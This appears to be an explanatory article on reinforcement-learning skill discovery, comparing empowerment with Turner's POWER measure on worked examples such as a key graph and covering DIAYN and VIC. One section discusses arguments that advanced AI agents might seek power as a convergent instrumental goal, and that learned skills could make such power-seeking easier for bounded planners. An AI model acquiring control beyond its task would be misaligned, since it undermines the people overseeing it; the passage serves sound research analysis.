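# Empowerment, Unsupervised Skill Discovery and the Abstractions That Increase an Agent's Control

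## Skills without rewards, and three senses of control

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act, usually from a reward that a designer has tied to a task, such as points in a game or ground covered by a robot. In a family of methods called unsupervised skill discovery, the agent practises before it has a task and learns reusable behaviours, or skills, that it can use when given one. Researchers often describe the result as an agent with more control over its environment. That description can refer to at least three different claims, and a set of skills can make one of them true without making the others true.

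### Acting without a task

The standard model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives, for each state s and action a, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of each possible next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. The usual aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

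Skill discovery keeps every part of the MDP except the reward. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls what remains a rewardless MDP. Among other things, it still determines which states the agent can reach, how quickly it can reach them, and which ones it can never leave.

A skill is a policy selected by a code z, which might be a whole number from 1 to 10 or a point on a sphere. The policy is written π(a | s, z), and each value of z gives a different behaviour. The agent picks a code, holds it fixed, and follows the corresponding policy for a while. Because the policy's actions depend on the current state, a skill can recover from accidents in a way that a memorised list of actions can't. For example, a robot running "go to the door" still gets there if someone shoves it on the way. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues,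 2025), a survey of the field, mostly uses an older formalism, the option, which adds to the policy a rule for where it may start and a rule for when it stops. Many skill-discovery methods make these rules trivial by letting every skill start anywhere and run for a fixed number of steps.

An intrinsic reward, a training signal that the agent computes from its own experience, steers the practice. One simple version rewards novelty. Each visit to a state gives a reward of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to that state so far, so the first visit gives 1, the fourth gives 1/2 and the hundredth gives 1/10. In skill discovery, the reward usually depends on z as well. The same state can give a high reward under one skill and a low reward under another, and this difference makes the skills diverge.

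Learning skills before a task is specified can help because rewards are often rare. A robot arm that moves at random may never stack two blocks, so it learns nothing from a reward for stacking. An arm that can already reach and grasp has a fair chance of succeeding by accident. The agent can also reuse its skills across tasks. Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a good set of skills can take more data and computation than solving a single task directly, so skill discovery makes most sense for an agent that will face many tasks. Even then, skills that don't suit the task can slow learning. A ready-made door-opening skill saves the agent from relearning the motor control, but it may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push.

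*Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) describes the usual two-stage procedure. The agent first trains π(a | s, z) on intrinsic reward alone. When a task arrives, the agent adapts one chosen skill using the task's own reward. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, studied the harder case where the later tasks are too varied or unfamiliar for any stored behaviour to solve on the first attempt. There, in a suite of grid worlds, agents that had practised on goals they set themselves explored and adapted better than agents that learned from scratch. They also did better than agents pre-trained with DIAYN, a well-known skill-discovery method, so it matters what the agent practises.

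### Two kinds of abstraction

Temporal abstraction means treating an extended course of action as a single choice. For example, "walk to the station" is one choice, though it takes a thousand steps. A skill is a temporal abstraction, so an agent with skills may be able to make a handful of decisions about which skill to run next instead of choosing hundreds of elementary actions.

State abstraction does something similar to the description of the world. It merges states whose differences it treats as irrelevant, much as a street map leaves out the colour of parked cars. Whether a merger is harmless depends on the goals the agent may later have. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) gives the example of two states in which the agent stands at the same spot beside a door that is locked in one state and open in the other. A description based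 only on how the agent got there merges the two states, because the same actions lead to both, but a description based on what the agent can do next has to keep them separate.

State abstraction and options constrain each other. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines which combinations of the two still allow an agent to represent a near-optimal policy. In one construction that does, each option can start from any state in one cluster of merged states and ends when the agent enters a different cluster. If the state abstraction merges "door locked" with "door open", no option in this construction can end with the unlocking of the door, because the agent stays in the same cluster when it unlocks it. The poor choice of state abstraction therefore leaves the agent without a separate skill for unlocking the door.

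### Where a skill leads, and how much that reveals

To say whether skills differ, one first needs a description of where each of them leads. The state after exactly n steps would do, but Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary. Much recent work uses the discounted state occupancy instead. Run the policy, stop it at a random time, and record the state; the occupancy is the probability distribution of that state. The stopping time is geometric, meaning that after every step the run ends with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9 it ends after one step with probability 0.1, after two with probability 0.09, after three with probability 0.081, and after ten steps on average. In symbols, the occupancy of state s from a start state s₀ is

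d(s | s₀) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · Pr(Sₜ = s | S₀ = s₀), with t running from 1 upwards.

A policy that spends its first step in a corridor and every later step in a kitchen has, at γ = 0.9, an occupancy of 0.1 on the corridor and 0.9 on the kitchen. At γ = 0.99 the corridor's share drops to 0.01, because a γ closer to 1 gives later steps more weight. Discounting weights rewards in the same proportions, so two policies with the same occupancy have the same expected discounted return under every reward function that depends only on the states they visit.

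Bastankhah and colleagues count from the first step after the start, as in the formula above, but Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, count from step zero, which always gives the start state a share of at least 1 − γ. The choice changes the numbers but rarely affects the argument.

Mutual information then measures how many bits one random quantity reveals about another. For a skill code Z and a final state S it is

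I(Z; S) = Σ p(z, s) · log₂ [ p(z, s) / (p(z) p(s)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of a skill and a state. It is zero when the two are independent. Suppose an agent has two skills, chooses between them by a fair coin, and always ends up in either a left room or a right room.

| Skill 1 ends in | Skill 2 ends in | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| left, always | right, always | 1 bit |
| left 90%, right 10% | right 90%, left 10% | 0.53 bits |
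| left, always | left 50%, right 50% | 0.31 bits |
| left 50%, right 50% | left 50%, right 50% | 0 bits |

In the 90% case, the two skills are equally likely before an observer sees where the agent ended up, which is one bit of uncertainty. Finding the agent in the left room shifts the odds to 90:10 in favour of skill 1, and finding it in the right room shifts them equally far towards skill 2. Either way, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the final state reveals 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the skill.

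Mutual information is symmetric, so the choice of skill also gives 0.53 bits of information about the final state, which is why mutual information can measure control. But it does not depend on what the states are. Two skills that end on neighbouring floor tiles score one bit, the same as two skills that end in different buildings, as long as the observer can tell the tiles apart.

### Three questions about control

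*Do the skills produce reliably different futures?* Effective empowerment is the mutual information between skill and future state for a particular skill set, starting from a given state. If "future state" means the room where the agent ends up, the effective empowerment of that pair of skills is the 0.53 bits in the table. It is a measure of a set of behaviours, and methods that reward skills for being identifiable try to increase it.

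*Do the skills lead to states from which the agent can do more?* Answering this means rating states. Potential empowerment is the largest mutual information that any skill set could achieve from a given state. POWER, from Turner and colleagues, is how well an optimal agent would do from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions and normalised.

The literature often blurs these two questions. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, introduces empowerment as a drive towards the states with the greatest control, then illustrates it in the same paragraph with methods that learn distinguishable skills. Ji and colleagues separate the questions with the example of a hiker on a mountain peak, where several trails lead down to different valleys. A set of skills with one trail each has high effective empowerment, but none of the skills leads to the peak, and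 each ends somewhere with fewer ways onward. A hiker who wants potential empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there. So even perfectly distinguishable skills can all take an agent to states where it has less control than before. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, therefore train a separate policy to seek out good starting points, and use the skills only to estimate how good a starting point is.

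*Does knowing the skills raise what a bounded agent can achieve?* Suboptimal POWER is the same average as POWER, but computed for the policies the agent can find instead of the optimal ones. Turner and colleagues motivate it with a lottery. Some policy has you buy the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win.

Their worked example is an environment with an astronomical number of actions. Half of them take the agent left and half take it right. On the left there are two endings, and half of the actions lead to each. On the right there are three, but two of them each require one specific action, while all the other actions lead to the third. The right side is typically better for an optimal agent because it offers more endings to choose from. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will in practice never find the two rare endings, so it has more to choose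 from on the left.

Teaching that agent the two rare actions would raise its suboptimal POWER without changing the environment or any state's POWER. Skills could help in the same way, by increasing what the agent can achieve from its current state, even if they never take it to a better one.

### Why the answer matters

Part of the interest comes from an argument about advanced AI. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, meaning that it is useful for such a wide range of final goals that agents with quite different aims would tend to pursue it. Formal versions of this claim often assume a very capable planner. Tarsney's agent faces a tree of future choices and adopts a strategy for the whole tree that maximizes expected utility. The original theorems of Turner and colleagues concern optimal policies,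 but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the results to many non-optimal decision procedures.

Temporal abstraction weakens, at least in theory, the objection that an agent with limited computation would not find the long, elaborate plans needed to gain power. If generic learning already packages control-increasing behaviour into skills that can each be selected as a single choice, a planner that looks only a few choices ahead could still seek power. There is some evidence that generic learning does package behaviour this way. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) studies models trained only to predict the next element of a sequence. Reinforcement learning applied to such a model's internal controllers, instead of its individual outputs, succeeded with sparse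 rewards in cases where the standard method failed. That result doesn't show whether the packaged behaviours increase control, and the answer may well depend on which sense of control is meant.

Even a clear yes would support only part of the argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money, for example, would help most people with most of their plans, but few of them rob banks to get it. Ready access to skills that increase control would make power easier to seek, but it wouldn't show that an agent's other values leave it willing to do so.

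### The key graph

Keys and doors turn up throughout this literature. In one grid world that Ji and colleagues use in the geometry paper, the agent can pick up a key at the end of a hallway, and with the key it can enter regions that are otherwise closed. The key graph strips this down to nine states in which every move has a certain outcome:

| State | Where one move leads |
|---|---|
| J, the start | D1, D2, D3 or K |
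| K, where the agent holds a key | R1, R2, R3 or R4 |
| D1, D2, D3, the dead ends | back to the same dead end |
| R1, R2, R3, R4, the rooms | back to the same room |

The agent cannot wait at J or K, and it can never leave a dead end or a room. A deterministic skill is therefore a route, such as J to D2, or J through K to R3. No skill can have K as its final destination, because an agent that picks up the key has to use it on the next move. Any value K has therefore comes from the four rooms behind it. K appears in a skill's occupancy only because the random stopping time sometimes falls while the agent is passing through.

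## Empowerment and POWER: two measures of what a state lets an agent do

Holding the key is valuable only because it opens rooms, so a measure of a state's value must depend on the futures an agent can reach from that state. Empowerment and POWER both depend on these futures, and on the key graph they rank the same first move highest. But because they scale differently, they can rank actions differently when an action's outcome is uncertain.

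### Empowerment as channel capacity

The earlier measure comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted a utility function that would suit any agent, so that a designer would not have to write a new one for every task. They noticed that many things animals and people seek are valuable because they bring options. Their examples include money, a chimpanzee's social status, and mobility in the board game Othello (the number of moves open to a player).

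Counting moves doesn't work in general, because different actions can have the same result. A companion paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, notes that an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived outcome has no control over the world. Control depends on how many outcomes the agent can reliably tell apart and choose between.

Information theory already had a quantity for this. Treat a sequence of n actions as a message and the state n steps later as the signal that arrives. If an observer can work out the actions from the state alone, the actions had distinct effects. The n-step empowerment of a state s is the capacity of this channel:

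Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | S₀ = s),

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions on action sequences. The original definition uses the agent's sensor reading in place of the state. The two versions agree when the sensors report the whole state, and the choice of description matters a good deal when they don't.

Capacity is the maximum mutual information over all the odds with which the agent could choose its skills. In the example from the first section, one skill always ends in the left room and the other ends in either room with equal probability. Choosing between them by a fair coin gives 0.31 bits. Ji and colleagues calculate that the best odds are to pick the reliable skill 60% of the time, which gives a capacity of 0.32 bits. The gain is tiny here, but the maximum is important because it makes empowerment depend on what the agent could do and not on how it happens to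 behave.

In a deterministic world the formula becomes a count. The actions fix the final state, so once the actions are known, no uncertainty about the state remains. The mutual information is then just the entropy of the final state, which can't exceed the logarithm of the number of reachable states. An agent can attain that limit by picking one action sequence for each reachable state and choosing evenly among them. So

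Eₙ(s) = log₂(number of states reachable in exactly n steps).

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment on an infinite grid where the agent can step in four directions or stand still. It can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, wherever it stands. They then added a box. If the box is immovable, it blocks some routes, and empowerment near it falls to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and perceive where it goes, empowerment near it rises to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 220 distinguishable outcomes, because the agent can finish in the same cell with the box in different places. The calculation needs no special term for boxes. It needs none for predators either, because after the agent dies all its actions have the same effect and its empowerment is zero.

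When actions have noisy outcomes, the count becomes an effective count. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) describes empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of successor states that the agent can induce. The 90% reliable pair of skills from the first section, with its 0.53 bits, has 1.44 effective outcomes, which is between no choice and a fully reliable choice of two. Jung and colleagues also computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid, where moves sometimes go wrong. Over the states they plotted, it ranged from about 5 effective outcomes to about 16. It was higher in the middle than in the corners, and it rose where the taxi could pick up or drop off a passenger.

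Noise also keeps empowerment usable in continuous spaces. Without it, every action would usually lead to a slightly different point, and empowerment would be at its maximum everywhere. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little artificial noise to deterministic simulations, which amounts to assuming that the agent can't act or perceive with unlimited precision.

### From action sequences to reactive skills

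Under the 2005 definition, the agent commits to all n actions in advance. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) acknowledges that the agent therefore selects actions "blindly", and notes that the definition could be generalised to use feedback. Feedback can matter a great deal in a noisy world, but it adds nothing in a deterministic world with a known starting state, because the agent can already predict everything it would see.

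Suppose a coin toss sets a switch to on or off after the agent's first move, and the agent's second move either flips the switch or leaves it alone. If the agent fixes both moves in advance, the switch ends up on half the time whichever moves it picks, so two-step empowerment is zero. An agent that looks at the switch before its second move can choose the final position, which gives it one bit of control. Capdepuy (2010) makes a similar point in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* with a logic gate whose output depends equally on the agent's input and on a random one. The agent has complete control over the output if it knows the random input and none if it doesn't.

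With feedback, actions depend on what the agent has seen, so they carry information about the environment's own randomness, and the ordinary mutual information between actions and outcome can overstate the agent's influence. Capdepuy instead uses directed information, which accounts for the order of events. Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the information between the future state and a skill code z, which the agent draws before it starts, rather than between the future state and the actions. Because z is independent of the environment's later randomness, any information the future state contains about z must come from the agent's behaviour.

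They make one more change, replacing the fixed horizon of n steps with the geometric stopping time from the first section. Write S₊ for the state at that random time. Potential empowerment is then

E_pot(s₀) = max I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s₀),

with the maximum over both the skill-conditioned policy π(a | s, z) and the distribution of skill codes. Effective empowerment is the same mutual information without the maximum, for one particular set of skills. Capdepuy had drawn this line already, between the information an agent could send with some controller and the information it does send with the controller it has. If every skill of an agent holding the key leads to room R1, its effective empowerment is zero, while its potential empowerment is that of a free choice among four rooms.

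Effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment, so the score of a trained skill set is a lower bound on how much control a state allows. A high score shows that the state allows a lot of control, but a low score may mean either that the state allows little or that training failed to find the control available.

### POWER as average optimal value

Turner and colleagues start from a view that some philosophers hold, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, a reward function R can play the part of a goal, and the optimal value V*_R(s, γ), the largest expected discounted return from s, says how well the agent could achieve it. Averaging over a distribution D of reward functions gives

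POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ], with R drawn from D.

POWER subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward for starting in s, whatever it does next. Later rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), a sum that grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by the inverse, (1 − γ)/γ, turns the total into a weighted average, so if every reward lies between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

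After these corrections, the quantity being averaged is the expected reward at a state drawn from the discounted occupancy, counted from the first step as in the first section. For each reward function, the agent picks the occupancy with the highest expected reward, and POWER is the average of those highest values. Potential empowerment and POWER therefore both depend on the set of occupancies that the agent can produce from s. Empowerment is large when those occupancies are easy to tell apart, while POWER is large when, for most reward functions, at least one of them gives a high expected reward.

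In the standard worked example, each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets an average reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose any one of n states and stay there gets the highest of n rewards, which averages n/(n + 1), or 2/3 for two states and 3/4 for three.

POWER-seeking is a comparison between actions at the same state. Action a seeks more POWER than action a′ if the expected POWER of the next state is at least as high after a as after a′. The comparison doesn't include the POWER of the current state, so an agent can take the most POWER-seeking action available and still end up with less POWER than it had.

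Turner and colleagues also prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A move that a patient agent can immediately undo therefore barely changes its POWER. Big changes come from moves that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as going through a door that locks behind the agent. By contrast, five-step empowerment in a maze can differ between neighbouring cells just because one is closer to a junction.

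### What "more options" guarantees

POWER depends on the reward distribution D. If D puts all its weight on a reward for being in a dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER of any state. Turner and colleagues therefore use symmetry to derive a claim that holds across reward distributions.

Their theorem compares two states, s and s′, counting only courses of behaviour that are strictly best for some reward function. Suppose that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every such course of behaviour at s′ into one available at s. Then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most reward distributions, at every discount factor. If s has another such course of behaviour left over, the reverse does not hold.

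Their example has two pairs of states. In the left pair, the agent can stay in its starting state or step to a neighbouring state, but it must return on the next step. In the right pair, it can also stay in the neighbouring state. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1], the right-hand starting state has a POWER of 2/3 at every γ. The left-hand starting state has a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls towards 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because an agent that prefers the neighbouring state can be there only every other step.

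"Most" here is a count over the distinct versions of a reward distribution that result from reassigning its rewards among the states. For any reward distribution, the theorem guarantees that at least as many versions give s more POWER than the other state as give it less.

On the key graph, one can hold such a vote between K and the dead end D1. Start with a reward of 1 for a single state and 0 everywhere else. There are nine versions, one for each state. K has more POWER in the four versions that reward a room, D1 has more in the one that rewards D1, and in the other four they tie at zero. More generally, whenever D1 wins under some distribution, swapping the rewards of D1 and R1 gives another distribution under which K wins. Different wins for D1 produce different wins for K, so D1 can't come out ahead. (Strictly, this example falls under a second version of the theorem, for the limit where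 γ reaches 1. The version for all γ requires the options to match from the very first step, and an agent can stay at D1 but not at K.)

The vote gives every version the same weight, but real goals may not be spread so evenly. Turner and colleagues note that people may be more likely to specify some versions than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The theorem concerns how many ways of assigning reward favour a state, so using it to predict the goals of an actual system requires a further premise.

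### Both measures on the key graph

The key graph is small enough to work everything out by hand. In the table, logarithms are base 2, occupancy counts start at the first step, and POWER is computed for independent uniform rewards with γ close to 1.

| State | One-step empowerment | Two-step empowerment | Potential empowerment, γ = 0.9 | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J, the start | 2 bits | 2.81 bits | 2.70 bits | 7/8 |
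| K, with the key | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4/5 |
| Any dead end or room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

From J the agent can reach four states in one step, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. After two steps it can be in any of three dead ends or four rooms, which gives log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits. From K it can reach the four rooms, which gives 2 bits at any horizon. One-step empowerment is therefore the same at J and K, because it counts the key as just another reachable state. Two-step empowerment is higher at J.

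Potential empowerment varies smoothly between these cases. At J it equals log₂(3 + 4^γ), which rises from 2 bits at γ = 0 to 2.81 at γ = 1. The 3 stands for the dead ends, which an observer can always identify. The 4^γ stands for the four rooms, which count for less than four when γ is below 1 because the random stopping time sometimes falls while the agent is at K, where the observer can't yet tell which room it is heading for. Counting from step zero, as Ji and colleagues do, multiplies every entry in that column by γ, so K has 1.8 bits at γ = 0.9, but the order of the states stays the same.

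The POWER values follow from the best-of-n rule. An agent at J can settle in any of seven places, so it gets the best of seven draws. An agent at K gets the best of four, and an agent in a dead end gets only one draw. At lower γ the value for J is slightly smaller, about 0.86 at γ = 0.9, because an agent that wants one of the rooms has to spend a step at K first.

A move can count as "seeking control" in this technical sense even if it reduces the agent's control, as long as the alternatives reduce it more. Going from J to K lowers POWER from 0.875 to 0.8, but it is still the POWER-seeking move because the agent has to leave J and every alternative leaves it with 0.5. Potential empowerment also favors K. At γ = 0.9, going to K lowers it by 0.7 bits, while going to a dead end would lower it by 2.7 bits, to zero.

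Both measures rise with the number of places to settle, so in noiseless cases like this they rank states in the same order. Doubling the number of places always adds one bit of empowerment, but it adds less and less POWER. Going from one place to two adds 1/6, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds about 0.0005. The measures can therefore rank actions differently when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one action always leads to a state with four places to settle, and another leads with equal probability to a state with 64 places or to a dead end. The second action has higher expected empowerment, 3 bits against 2, but lower expected POWER, 0.74 against 0.80. An agent that maximizes expected empowerment would choose the second action, and a POWER-seeking agent would choose the first. Noise in the outcomes available from a state can also reverse the ranking of states.

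### Turner's objections to empowerment

Turner and colleagues argue in an appendix that POWER is a better measure than empowerment for MDPs. They criticize the n-step definition of empowerment from 2005, and using discounted occupancies instead resolves some of their objections but not all.

One objection is that the horizon n is arbitrary and ignores the agent's discount factor γ. The occupancy-based definition uses γ to set the timescale, as POWER does. Someone still has to choose γ, but an MDP with discounted rewards already requires that choice, so the objection no longer seems persuasive.

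A related complaint is that empowerment may not converge as the horizon grows. Consider a hub with two side rooms, where every move from the hub leads to a side room and every move from a side room leads back. Starting from the hub, the agent can be in either side room after an odd number of steps, so empowerment at the hub is 1 bit. After an even number it must be back at the hub, so empowerment is 0. Potential empowerment at the hub, by contrast, is 1/(1 + γ) bits, the share of the occupancy that falls outside the hub, and this tends to half a bit as γ approaches 1. Potential empowerment has such a limit in every finite environment, because only finitely many deterministic policies matter, the occupancy of each one converges, and channel capacity changes continuously with the occupancies.

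The newer definition doesn't resolve the remaining complaint, which concerns control over the whole route. Suppose the agent passes through one of two black states and then settles in one of two red states. In the first environment, each black state leads to a different red state. In the second, the agent can reach either red state from either black state. The second environment offers more control because the agent can choose any combination of black and red states. But n-step empowerment is 1 bit in both environments at every horizon, because the agent has only two possible states at each step.

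Potential empowerment is also 1 bit in both environments. It depends on a single state observed at a random time, which may reveal the agent's choice of black state or its choice of red state, but never both. POWER, however, is lower when the choices are tied together (about 0.62, with uniform rewards and γ = 1/2) than when they are independent (about 0.67).

Turner and colleagues mention a possible repair, which is to measure the capacity between behaviour and the entire trajectory. That gives 1 bit for the tied choices and 2 bits for the independent ones. Klyubin and colleagues had already noted in the original *Empowerment* paper that a sequence of sensor readings could replace the single final reading. The objection therefore applies to a common choice of what to observe, not to channel capacity itself. However, the repaired measure counts walking round the left side of a table and walking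 round the right side as different outcomes, so an agent could raise its empowerment through variations in route that are irrelevant to nearly every goal.

### When seeking POWER is a detour

The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents will tend to seek it. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in a second appendix. The agent can go north, to a state with a POWER of 3/4, or north-east, to a state with a POWER of 2/3. With independent uniform rewards, going north is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions, and going north-east is optimal for the other 2/3.

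A simple map reproduces these numbers. A lookout lies to the north, and the agent can stay there for good. A fork lies to the north-east, with paths to two valleys. The agent can stay in either valley but not at the fork. Another path leads from the lookout to the fork. An agent at the lookout can settle in any of three places, and an agent at the fork in only two, which gives 3/4 and 2/3 when γ is close to 1. The lookout is the best of the three places a third of the time, and then the agent should go north. Otherwise one of the valleys is best, and going through the lookout wastes a step.

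A patient agent loses almost no reward by taking the wasted step. Optimality probability, the chance that an action is optimal for a reward function drawn from the distribution, ignores how much better the optimal action is. POWER is an average, so it does reflect the size of the difference. Going north is occasionally much better and usually very slightly worse, so it has the higher POWER and the lower optimality probability. An agent that moves towards higher empowerment would make the same detour, because in the limit the lookout has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits and the fork has 1 bit.

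The two quantities do agree when actions lead to separate sets of final outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues prove that, for an agent maximizing average reward, the action with the larger set then tends both to lead to more POWER and to be optimal. They think such forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions. The start of the key graph is such a fork, because the rooms and the dead ends can't be reached from each other. With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, picking up the key is optimal for 4/7 of reward functions, and each dead end is optimal for 1/7.

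## Learning skills by making them distinguishable

Potential empowerment is a maximum over every possible set of skills, and nobody can search them all outside toy environments. Mutual-information skill learning instead starts with one set of skills and improves it by trial and error. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each step or each run, but mutual information is a property of the whole skill set, and computing it requires probabilities the agent doesn't know.

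### From mutual information to a reward

The mutual information between a skill code and a state is the uncertainty about the code before anyone sees the state, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) = E[ log p(z | s) − log p(z) ].

The first term is easy, because the designer or the agent chooses the skill distribution p(z). The second depends on p(z | s), the probability that skill z was running given that the agent is in state s. Calculating this with Bayes' rule requires the probability of reaching s under every skill, which depends on how the environment works.

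*The IM Algorithm* (Barber and Agakov, 2003), a paper about sending messages over noisy channels, avoids this calculation by putting a guess q(z | s) in place of p(z | s). The cost of guessing badly is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions that is never negative:

I(Z; S) = E[ log q(z | s) − log p(z) ] + E[ KL( p(· | s) ‖ q(· | s) ) ].

Dropping the last term leaves a lower bound,

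I(Z; S) ≥ E[ log q(z | s) − log p(z) ],

where the average runs over codes drawn from p(z) and states that the skills really reach. The bound is exact when q equals the true p(z | s).

In the first section's example, two skills end in the left and right rooms with 90% reliability and carry 0.53 bits. If q gives 90:10 odds, the bound is also 0.53 bits. If q gives 60:40 odds, which are too cautious, the bound falls to 0.20 bits. Odds of 99:1 are too extreme and lower it to 0.32 bits, because the one run in ten that ends in the wrong room reduces the average so much. A poor q can therefore only understate the agent's control, at least when there is enough data to estimate the average well.

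In skill learning, q is the skill discriminator, usually a neural network that learns to name the skill from the state. The quantity inside the average is a number that the agent can compute whenever it visits a state, so it can serve as a reward:

r(s, z) = log q(z | s) − log p(z).

A policy that earns a higher average reward raises the lower bound, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can train it. With ten equally likely skills, the reward is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, if the discriminator assigns the right skill a probability of 1. The reward is 0 if it assigns all ten skills equal probability, and −3.32 bits if it assigns the right skill a probability of only 0.01.

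*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced DIAYN, explains why the method keeps log p(z) in the reward even though it is constant when all skills are equally likely. Without it, the reward is never positive, so an agent that can end an episode early does best by ending it immediately, for example by falling over. Including the term makes the reward at least zero wherever the discriminator does no worse than chance.

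### One round of training

A typical training loop repeats four steps:

1. Draw a skill code z from p(z).
2. Run the policy π(a | s, z) with that code held fixed, and record the states.
3. Adjust the discriminator so that it gives z a higher probability in those states.
4. Adjust the policy so that, under code z, it collects more of the reward log q(z | s) − log p(z).

The skills begin as near-copies of one another, and the loop amplifies any accidental differences. Suppose there are only two skills, and skill 1 ends in the left room 55% of the time while skill 2 ends there 45% of the time. Once the discriminator has learned this, skill 1 earns 0.14 bits for ending on the left and loses 0.15 for ending on the right. This weak push to the left is enough to change the policy. When the split has grown to 70:30, skill 1 earns 0.49 bits on the left and loses 0.74 on the right. The process can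 continue until each skill has a room to itself and earns a full bit every time, but the loop does not favor either assignment of skills to rooms.

The discriminator and the policy both raise the same lower bound, so Eysenbach and colleagues call the loop a cooperative game. They contrast it with adversarial methods, in which one model's gain is another's loss and training can be unstable. The cooperative loop can still be hard to train. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016), an earlier paper that used the same reward, found that the loop worked in small grid worlds with simple linear models but failed with neural networks. Gregor and colleagues suspected that the reward was too noisy and changed too much as the agent learned. The loop worked again when they alternated between training the policy with the reward fixed and updating the reward with the policy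 fixed.

### Which states the discriminator sees

The derivation does not specify what "the state" is or how p(z) is chosen. Three well-known methods differ in these details and learn noticeably different skills.

In **Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC)**, the discriminator receives only the states where a skill begins and ends, and p(z) can be learned too. The agent can take any route, so two routes to the same place count as one skill. Gregor and colleagues illustrate the learned distribution with three skills, of which one leads to state A and two lead to state B. If the agent picks each skill a third of the time, it gets 0.92 bits of control over where it ends up. If it picks the first skill half the time, it gets the full bit, however it divides the other half between the two duplicates. Learning p(z) therefore performs the maximization over probabilities in the definition of channel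 capacity.

VIC's skills react to the state as they go, unlike the fixed action sequences in the original definition of empowerment. The paper compared the two in a 25-by-25 grid of four rooms where the agent gets random pushes. Reactive behaviour over 25 steps could reliably reach the equivalent of about 46 different end points, compared with about 5 for fixed sequences.

That experiment used a second version of VIC, in which the agent's own actions replace the separate skill code and the discriminator tries to recover those actions from the final observation. In a four-room grid without the random pushes, this version reached the equivalent of about 403 end points and spread its runs almost evenly over the reachable places. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) later showed that this version's reward is biased in stochastic environments, so training can settle on a suboptimal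 solution.

**DIAYN** shows the discriminator every state a skill visits, one at a time, and fixes p(z) so that all skills are equally likely. It also adds a bonus for acting randomly. The whole objective is

H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z),

where the last term is the entropy of the actions within a skill. In practice, Eysenbach and colleagues gave that term a weight of 0.1.

"Diversity Is All You Need" reports that learning p(z) leaves most skills with little practice, so it keeps p(z) fixed. When p(z) is learned, a skill that is slightly easier to identify earns more reward, so the agent picks it more often, and the extra practice makes it easier still to identify. In a comparison on three simulated control tasks with 50 skills, learning p(z) cut the effective number of skills about tenfold. The fault is in the training process, not the objective. At the optimum, learning p(z) can only help,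 as the example with states A and B shows. But during training, a duplicate skill that the agent stops choosing never gets the practice that might have made it different.

Scoring every state gives the agent feedback throughout the run, not only at the end. It also discourages skills from visiting the same states, because they get little reward where the discriminator can't tell them apart. Eysenbach and colleagues tested whether skills could still overlap. They started an agent in a hallway that opened into a large room, and the skills learned to walk down the hallway together and separate in the room. But every route in that environment began in the hallway. When the agent can avoid a shared stretch, it gets more reward for doing so.

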